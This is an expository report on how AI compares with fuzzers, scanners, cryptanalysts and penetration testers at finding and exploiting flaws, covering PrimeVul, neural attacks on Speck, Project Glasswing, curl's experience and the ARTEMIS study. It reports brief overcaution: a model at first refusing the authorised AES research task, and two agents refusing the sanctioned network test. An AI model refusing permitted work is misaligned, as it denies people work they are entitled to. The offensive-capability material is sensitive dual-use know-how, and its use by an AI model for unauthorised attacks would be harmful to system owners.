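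### Detectors of vulnerable code

Other researchers trained models to recognise flaws by reading code, without running it. The usual task is to decide whether a single function contains a vulnerability. Most studies score the models by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed functions that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

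F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul, a popular dataset.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined the data behind such scores. BigVul's makers collected code changes that fixed known flaws and labelled every function touched by such a change as vulnerable. But programmers often edit harmless functions in the same change, for instance to adjust spacing or update a call to the repaired function. According to an earlier manual check, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul were actually vulnerable.

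The test data had also leaked into the training data. Exact copies of functions in the training set made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in the BigVul dataset and 18.9% in CVEFixes. Random splitting caused a subtler leak, because a model could be trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the older, flawed version.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They removed duplicates, trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%. When they checked samples by hand, 86% to 92% of the labels were correct.

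| StarCoder2: trained on, tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws missed, with false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| BigVul, PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul, PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% |

The widely cited fall from 68% to 3% compares the first two rows. In both, the model was trained on BigVul's bad labels. When it was trained on PrimeVul's data, it reached 18%, so the gap between 68% and 18% is a fairer measure of how much BigVul overstated the model's ability.

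Even that gap is partly due to how F1 is calculated, because F1 falls when flaws are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 74% if one function in ten is flawed, but 38% if one in a hundred is. Correcting the labels made flawed functions much rarer in PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by giving flawed functions more weight in training. That hardly helped, but it doesn't rule the explanation out, because changing the weights in training doesn't change how F1 is calculated.

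The last column doesn't have this problem, because it holds the false-alarm rate fixed. By that measure, StarCoder2 caught 31% of the flaws on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one. The decline is smaller than in the headline figures, but the result is still poor. On PrimeVul's test set, it means finding about 72 real flaws, missing about 623 and raising up to 126 false alarms. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that called every function harmless would score 97.3%, better than all five models that Ding and colleagues trained.

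They also showed models pairs consisting of a flawed function and its repaired version. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, labelled both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It did worse than chance mainly because it gave both functions the same label in 79% of pairs, while random guessing does so in about half. When GPT-4 gave them different labels, it was right about 61% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

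PrimeVul showed that scores were inflated, but it didn't measure uplift, because Ding and colleagues compared the models with each other and with guessing, not with conventional code scanners. They also doubted that the task was fair, because whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere, such as whether another function has already checked the input.

PrimeVul was still in use in 2026. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested models on incomplete code and found that general-purpose ones were still weak, including GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A specially trained seven-billion-parameter model did best. The 2024 finding still holds for models of this class when they judge fragments of code, but it doesn't apply to the agents of 2026, which can read a whole project, run it to check suspected flaws, and find previously unknown ones.

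### Neural attacks on small ciphers

A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size blocks by applying the same scrambling function, called a round, many times. Speck32/64 has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has pairs of texts encrypted that differ in a chosen way. If certain differences between the encrypted texts are more common than chance would produce, the attacker can tell the cipher's output from random data. A method that does this is called a distinguisher, and it helps to recover the key. The attacker guesses part of the key, undoes the last round with it, and checks whether the distinguisher recognises the result. Traditional distinguishers usually rest on the Markov assumption, which treats the rounds as independent. The probability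 that a difference follows a particular path through r rounds is then a simple product:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_r

In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to act as the distinguisher, using pairs of encrypted texts, some real and some random. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) recounts that it outperformed traditional distinguishers on Speck with five to eight rounds. Gohr then used it to recover keys from Speck with 11 and 12 rounds, and others improved on his attacks.

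| Attack on Speck32/64 | Computing, in cipher runs | Chosen texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rounds, conventional (2014) | 2^51 | 2^19 | not given |
| 12 rounds, Gohr (2019) | 2^43.4 | 2^23 | 40% |
| 12 rounds, later neural attack | 2^43 | 2^18.6 | 83% |
| 13 rounds, conventional (2014) | 2^57 | 2^25 | not given |
| 13 rounds, later neural attack | about 2^51 | 2^29 | 82% |

Gohr's 12-round attack took about 200 times less computing than the conventional one, but it needed 16 times as many chosen texts and failed more often than it succeeded. In *Conditional Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2021) judged its overall requirements comparable with those of traditional attacks. They also presented the first practical 13-round attack, which at that stage succeeded 21% of the time. The later 12-round attack needs less computing and fewer texts than the conventional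 one. These comparisons require converting the network's running time into an equivalent number of cipher runs. For the 13-round attack, the conversion includes a correction of about a factor of five for the use of a graphics card. After that correction, the attack still needs less computing than the conventional one, but more texts.

A 2021 analysis by Benamira and colleagues explained much of Gohr's result. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) reports that the network had learned a good approximation of the cipher's table of difference probabilities, which cryptanalysts already used, plus some additional information. The network's gain over the standard method came from this additional information, which probably lies in the encrypted texts themselves. The network receives those texts in full, while the standard method uses only the difference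 between them.

The gain also appeared on another cipher, Simeck, against an unusually strong baseline. For *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023), the researchers computed the full distribution of differences that one chosen input difference produces, for up to 13 rounds. Their neural networks beat distinguishers based on that distribution at nine and ten rounds. They also trained networks for 11 and 12 rounds but claimed no lead for those. They used these tools to carry out the first practical attacks on 16 and 17 rounds of Simeck.

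Progress since then has been slow. Neural attacks have reached 14 rounds of Speck, but the 14-round attack does so by trying every possible key for one additional round, because longer distinguishers, neural or classical, are hard to build. Recent work has mostly addressed related problems or reduced the computing resources needed. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) applies neural networks to another kind of statistical attack, and the 2026 quantization work aims to make Gohr's network lighter. Gohr's improvement has held up, but it applies to small ciphers with rounds removed.

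### Learning with errors

Some of the encryption that NIST has standardised to withstand quantum computers relies on a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many lists of numbers a and, for each list, a number

b = a · s + e (mod q)

where s is a secret list, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal s once there were enough equations. With them, the usual elimination of unknowns makes the errors pile up until they hide the answer. Conventional attacks turn the problem into a search for a very short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

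The SALSA family of machine-learning attacks trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on such equations. *SALSA PICANTE* (2023) describes the original attack as a demonstration for sparse binary secrets, which are mostly zeros with a few ones. This restriction makes the problem far easier, because only about 2^58 of the 2^256 binary secrets of length 256 contain exactly ten ones. PICANTE also runs lattice reduction, the main conventional technique, on the data before training, so it is better described as a hybrid than as a rival to lattice methods.

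For years, most researchers compared attacks on this problem using theoretical estimates. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on the same problems, with settings closer to the standards than those of the existing public challenge. They tested SALSA, a standard lattice attack, a newer attack called Cool&Cruel, and a combined lattice and search attack that nobody had implemented before. Running the attacks is a much better way to compare them than relying on estimates, but Emily Wenger and Kristin Lauter had helped to develop SALSA, and the team extended SALSA and Cool&Cruel for the test. A comparison by outsiders would carry more weight, and *TAPAS* (2025) makes one easier by providing ready-made datasets. For now, machine learning is worth trying on sparse secrets, but it hasn't displaced lattice methods, and the secrets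 in NIST's encryption standard aren't sparse.

### Frontier models as cryptanalysts

Each of the networks described so far was built for a single task. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented attacks that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had devised. The baseline for each was the best attack of its kind that people had published.

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
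|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a signature scheme | whole scheme | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 text pairs, 2^86 steps | under 2^30 texts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| AES-128, the most widely used cipher | 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen texts | 200 to 800 times faster |

HAWK is a candidate in a NIST competition for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, which cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly advised on project management. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as before, which would make it much less appealing.

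The AES attack also cost about $100,000. At first the model refused to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied, and a researcher had to prompt it several times to look for something new. It then ran for about a week with little human help. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct.

None of these attacks endangers a system in use. HAWK isn't deployed, AES and LEA have more rounds than the model could break, and no attacker will obtain 2^105 chosen texts. In his blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green attributes the HAWK result to a much more thorough application of known tools and finds the AES result much less interesting. His explanation of the HAWK result is fair, but attackers also benefit from thoroughness, and the specialists reviewing HAWK had the same tools.

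The smallest of the three gains was against AES, which cryptographers have studied most. This suggests that the model's advantage is greatest where experts have spent the least time. The model beat the published record, but the results don't show that it beats people on an equal budget, because nobody has tested whether a team of cryptographers given $100,000 would have found the same flaw in HAWK. People have also broken candidates in such competitions, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop.

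Anthropic and three universities have since released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. According to a summary quoted in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), they expect AI attacks to soon match the best published attacks and in some cases surpass them. Mythos Preview has already surpassed the best published attacks on HAWK and LEA.

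### How to recognise an inflated result

The easiest way to spot a weak baseline is to ask what a practitioner would run today. For fuzzing that is AFL++, so a recent paper that reports a gain only over AFL does not show whether its method beats the current tool. A custom measure of success, such as the edge counts in the NEUZZ work, is another warning sign, because readers cannot check whether the baseline did as well as it does in other people's tests.

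The typical sign of leaked test data is a high score that falls sharply on newer data or data from another source. Readers can often spot the problem earlier, in the description of the method. If the researchers split the data at random rather than by date, near-copies have probably ended up in both the training and test sets. Copies can remain even when researchers say they removed duplicates. Duplicates had been removed from the DiverseVul dataset, but Ding and colleagues still found copies of 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions in the training set, because the earlier check had treated functions with different spacing as different.

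When a paper gives the budget only in hours and one side also uses a graphics card or a remote model, the comparison probably leaves out some of the resources that side used. SDLLMFuzz ran on a machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, which is too small for a large language model, so the model presumably ran elsewhere. *Hybrid Fuzzing* describes an open-weight model as having no API cost, but that model ran on A100s, which are expensive graphics processors. The evaluation of G²FUZZ is more careful and counts the tokens used in a day of fuzzing.

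Fuzzing is random, so one tool can beat another by luck, and a single figure with no range around it is a sign of too few repeat runs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found that 17 of 32 fuzzing papers didn't report how many runs they had made. In the experiments in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), AFL clearly outperformed a variant called AFLFast after ten runs, but the two were level after 30. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, found that disregard for the guidelines on statistical tests was still widespread. Its attempt to reproduce the claims of eight papers didn't fully confirm them.

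The number of runs needed depends on the claim. It takes many runs to show that one fuzzer usually beats another, but one working attack is enough to show that a cipher has a weakness. Anyone can check the attacks on HAWK and LEA by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack program recovers it. Estimating how often a model would find such an attack on a new cipher also takes many attempts, with the failures counted.

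## Comparing AI with existing ways of finding software flaws

Finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are different tasks. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that uses a flaw to do something the program should prevent, such as running an attacker's commands. Fuzzers and code scanners find flaws but don't normally turn them into exploits, a task that has been left to experts. So the right baseline depends on which task the AI performed.

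### GPT-4 and two scanners

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early claim, which was about exploitation. It tested AI agents on 15 known flaws in open-source software, nearly all from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An agent built on GPT-4 had a web browser, a command line, web search and the published description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15, with five attempts per flaw. Nine other language models exploited none, and neither did ZAP or Metasploit, two free programs that security testers use.

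ZAP looks for weaknesses in websites, and Metasploit is mainly a collection of ready-made exploits that a person chooses and launches. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that neither program can exploit flaws autonomously, and that they could not run either program on several of the 15 flaws. Both programs were almost certain to score zero, so GPT-4's higher score is weak evidence of its ability.

A person given the same descriptions as the agent would have been a better baseline. Fang and colleagues estimated that the agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for an expert who earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour. However, they assumed the half hour without timing anyone.

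GPT-4 also relied heavily on the descriptions. Without them, it identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited only one. The agent could search the web, so some of its successes may have drawn on instructions that other people had posted. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Chris Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusions and pointed out that the dataset was small and consisted mostly of common types of flaw in web frameworks.

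Still, real attackers also have the descriptions, and many organisations install patches late. The study supports only the claim that in 2024 one model could turn some published descriptions into working attacks. Its 87% success rate does not measure the ability to find new flaws.

By 2026 models could do this on much harder software. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws by itself. For comparison, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Those times probably include periods when nobody was working on the flaw, so they probably overstate the labour that the model replaced.

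### Code that fuzzers had already covered

Software that conventional tools have tested for years provides a much stronger baseline. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes about a thousand open-source projects, so any flaw a model finds in them is one that fuzzing has missed. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with a fuzzer, and reports 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 of these projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23.

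Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, found its first real flaw in 2024, in the widely used database program SQLite. The following year it found another that, according to Google, was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation* quotes a Google executive who believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attempt. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that the flaw scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, which counts as high but not critical. Big Sleep then found 20 more flaws in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg.

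These were real flaws in well-tested code, but Google has not disclosed how Big Sleep works, so outsiders can't repeat its searches at a known budget. Big Sleep also didn't find every flaw in the code it searched. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how another agent started from a Chrome flaw that Big Sleep had reported and found a second one with the same root cause in a neighbouring component.

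Since 2023, Google has used language models to improve its fuzzing of Chrome, and in early 2026 it built an agent on its Gemini models to search for flaws in the browser (Google, 2026). Two releases that year fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Google credits AI for the increase. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how much more Google spent on the search, but a little extra fuzzing is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

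### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for fully automatic systems that find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%) that the organisers had planted in the code, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

DARPA also published higher figures of 86% found and 68% repaired. These fit 54 and 43 flaws out of a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems had identified, but that share would be 80% (43 of 54).

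The systems also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence of new capability than planted ones. Twelve were in Java projects and six in C projects, and maintainers had independently found one of the 18.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task and contrasted it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outside researchers, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task could involve demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, assessing someone else's report, or a combination of these. The teams spent $359,000, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each, and found only 72 different flaws, at a cost of about $5,000 per flaw. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of finding a flaw, because several teams were searching the same code and also repairing it.

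The competition doesn't isolate what the language models contributed either, because the systems combined them with fuzzing and other conventional analysis. The models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, and the rest went on other computing.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox and sent its developer, Mozilla, 112 bug reports, all of which proved correct. Mythos Preview, the successor they announced in April, found far more. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report running each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached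 grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

That comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, but it measures progress between models, not improvement over conventional methods. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports two findings that bear more directly on fuzzers and human reviewers: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had executed five million times without detecting the problem.

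Neither flaw would give an attacker control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw let anyone who could connect to a computer crash it remotely. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. They chose these examples partly because maintainers had already fixed them, which was true of under 1% of the model's findings at the time.

Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws after a month that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found with Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6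 two versions earlier.

A few partners compared the model with their previous methods. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These partners already had professional security teams, so the baseline was strong. But the budgets were unequal, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

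### How many of the findings hold up

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software, which cover all its Claude models.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

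The 94% validity rate is impressive for software that people have tested for years, but it depends on a generous definition. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as valid. Of the reports that maintainers received, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without an outside check.

Estimates of severity fell as more people checked them. In April, outside experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real flaws but only 62% to be of high or critical severity.

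Maintainers were stricter still. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings with ratings from both sides high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information. Maintainers had rated only some of the findings, so the gap may be different for the rest.

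The small number of patches has made some experts suspicious. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding the details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic attributes the delay to overworked maintainers, some of whom asked it to send reports more slowly. Its public record also includes a hash of each finding, so that outsiders can later verify that nobody has altered the details.

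Garrity questioned the validity rate because the September record contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed. But Anthropic also marks a finding as withdrawn when it edits and re-enters it, so the 245 aren't all false alarms. The 629 patches are a cautious minimum for the number of useful findings, and the 6,009 valid findings are too high a count of distinct, serious flaws.

### What happened at curl

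The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, have published unusually detailed accounts of what AI found in their code. They had already fuzzed the code for years and regularly ran conventional code scanners on it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) reports that one scan with Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team checked them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

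Stenberg judged that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser, although they find new instances of familiar mistakes rather than new kinds. Before Mythos Preview examined curl, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's single finding therefore measures what it added to those tools, not what it added to fuzzing.

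Even by that measure, one scan was a poor guide to how many flaws remained. The next release of curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, and AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, found six of them. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release with fixes for 22 more, including one of high severity, a rating the project had used only twice since 2021. Stenberg didn't say who or what had found them.

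In November, a newer Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own validity rate. But only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had raised during the year.

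By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, its total since the project began had been 188. AI wasn't responsible for all 81, since many people were also looking harder, but researchers were using it extensively. Years of fuzzing had clearly missed many flaws that other methods could find.

### Whether the same money would have found them

Published costs for several searches allow a rough comparison. The largest of these searches, run by OpenAI, found 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user greater control of a machine. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) puts the cost of that search at about $1.2 million in model use.

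| Search | Spending | Findings | Spending per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | $359,000 | 72, including 54 planted | about $5,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen | a few hundred dollars |
| OpenAI's models on Linux | about $1.2 million | 948 | about $1,270 |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the targets and the standards for a finding differ. The totals also leave out most of the human work of checking. In curl's case, checking 45 reports took the team several days. The totals do include failed attempts, as they should, because Carlini and colleagues couldn't have known in advance which of their thousand runs would find the OpenBSD flaw. The run that found it cost under $50.

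More fuzzing would probably not have found the FFmpeg flaw for about $10,000, the cost of Mythos Preview's whole search of FFmpeg. A fuzzer guided by new coverage gives little priority to inputs that only reach lines it has already run, and this flaw appeared only under conditions that ordinary video files never meet. Five million executions had already failed to produce those conditions. Better-designed fuzzing might have produced them, but nobody has reported spending another $10,000 on it as a control.

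Estimating what human experts would have found for the same money is harder. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed, $20,000 pays for 400 hours, or ten weeks of one expert's time, and a top specialist would cost much more. Developers overlooked the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, but they may never have spent ten weeks looking for flaws in that part of the system. A proper test would give experts and a model the same code, the same money and no hints. The published searches show that models find flaws that fuzzers and reviewers had missed, but not how many a well-paid human team would have found instead.

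Another dispute is over how much of the success is due to the most advanced models. Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. *Look Here, Then Decide* cites work by a researcher named Fort, who showed small open-weight models the functions in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. The small models often recognised the same bugs, and Fort argued that the advantage came from the system around the model.

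But selecting the right function gives away much of the answer, as the descriptions did for GPT-4. A small model would have to find that function among thousands of harmless ones without raising too many false alarms. To address this, the system in *Look Here, Then Decide* uses small models only to rank code for closer inspection. If such designs work well, attackers won't need a frontier model to find many of these flaws.

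### A planted flaw and a real one

*The Offensive Frontier*, an August 2026 report from the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes a result that seems to contradict the large numbers from Chrome and Linux. Researchers at the firm gave 18 models compiled software, the form in which computers run programs, without the more readable source code. One target was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large, widely used library with a real flaw that the models could not have seen before. According to the report, models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but nine frontier models all scored zero on the real one. One of the nine examined the component containing the flaw and judged it safe.

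The same paragraph then says that Anthropic's frontier models did identify the real flaw and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report never reconciles these statements. It is also unclear why eight of the 18 models in the ranking score zero for vulnerability research, when that score includes the planted flaw on which models supposedly did so well.

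Most likely, strong models found the planted flaw easily and nearly all failed on the real one. This is a good reason to distrust scores based on planted flaws, including the 77% in DARPA's final. But the test included only one real flaw, so it doesn't establish how often models miss them. The models also had no supporting software or source code, whereas the searches of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and curl used the source code.

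Booz Allen didn't report how a fuzzer or a human analyst would have done on the same library, so the test can't show whether AI is better or worse than existing methods. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks.

### Computing budget in place of headcount

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan described asking agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He set six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents produced more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

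Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or around $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

Heelan argues from this that the number of tokens a group can afford, not the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits. His argument requires that an agent can search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has succeeded. Exploit development meets both conditions, because a program can test automatically whether an exploit does what it should. As Heelan made the tasks harder, he could still solve them by spending more on tokens, until his budget ran out.

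He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. He also notes that the agents relied on known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, rather than defeating any protection in a fundamentally new way.

Results with Mythos Preview three months later largely removed the first caveat. Carlini and colleagues had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. These are the clearest cases of models doing work that fuzzers and scanners can't do, so the only meaningful baseline is a skilled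 person. Neither Heelan nor Carlini and colleagues measured how long such a person would take.

People had become the bottleneck in Project Glasswing, where they checked reports, judged severity and wrote repairs. An attacker can skip nearly all of that work, so the bottleneck is not strong evidence against Heelan. The attacker needs only one working exploit, and can discard every false alarm that the automatic check rejects. The human limit therefore slows defenders more than attackers, at least until maintainers automate more of the repair work.

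Heelan restricts the argument to work that an agent can do offline, where it can fail as many times as its budget allows. A wrong move inside a victim's network can alert the defenders and end the operation, and extra tokens can't undo that. He therefore considers his experiments much weaker evidence about gaining entry, moving between machines and staying undetected.

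## Comparing AI agents with professionals on whole networks

An attacker usually needs more than one flaw to reach anything valuable inside an organisation. After getting into the first machine, the attacker has to map the network, obtain other users' passwords or privileges, and move between machines to reach the target. Heelan doubted that his results on exploits would carry over to this kind of work, because a mistake can alert the defenders. Organisations pay penetration testers to break in this way and report the weaknesses, so these professionals are the natural baseline for agents. A 2025 study tested agents and professionals on the same real network. AISI's simulated networks provide longer and more tightly controlled tests, but AISI has used them mainly to compare models with each other.

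### How testers build and score a network attack

Testers decide where the attacker starts. In AISI's first two ranges, the agent already had access to the network, so the results don't show whether it could have broken in. Testers also choose the defences, which may include software that blocks suspicious actions and staff who notice and respond to intruders. An agent that does well on an undefended network can move through it, but may not be able to avoid detection.

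Testers divide the attack into steps to give credit for partial progress. The goal in The Last Ones is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with five runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. The scaffold condenses earlier text during the run so that it can continue for that long.

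Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent completes each step with probability r, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of completing all n steps is

P = rⁿ

If any failed step ends a 32-step attack, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes about 3% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 98% finishes about 52%. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, so their results won't match these figures exactly. But the calculation shows how a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that finishes about half the time.

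A completion rate based on few runs is imprecise. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals to attack a large research university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The network had about 8,000 machines. Everyone started with an ordinary student account and a computer loaded with standard testing tools. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

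They gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model plans the work and assigns tasks to other models, which can work in parallel. A separate module checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used five different models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 to carry out the tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

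Each flaw earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and for technical difficulty. The difficulty score combined how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and how hard it was to exploit (E):

difficulty = D + E if the participant exploited the flaw
difficulty = D − 0.2 × E if the participant only confirmed it

This formula rewards people who complete an attack. It differs from normal penetration testing, which values easily exploited flaws because attackers will use them first.

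| Place (of 15) | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

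Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled while still exploring the network.

The second place doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. The mixed version of ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone. The winner had also done significant reconnaissance before receiving the test computer, so the time budgets weren't quite equal. But each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The study shows that an agent could match good professionals over ten hours in 2025, but it doesn't show how often one would.

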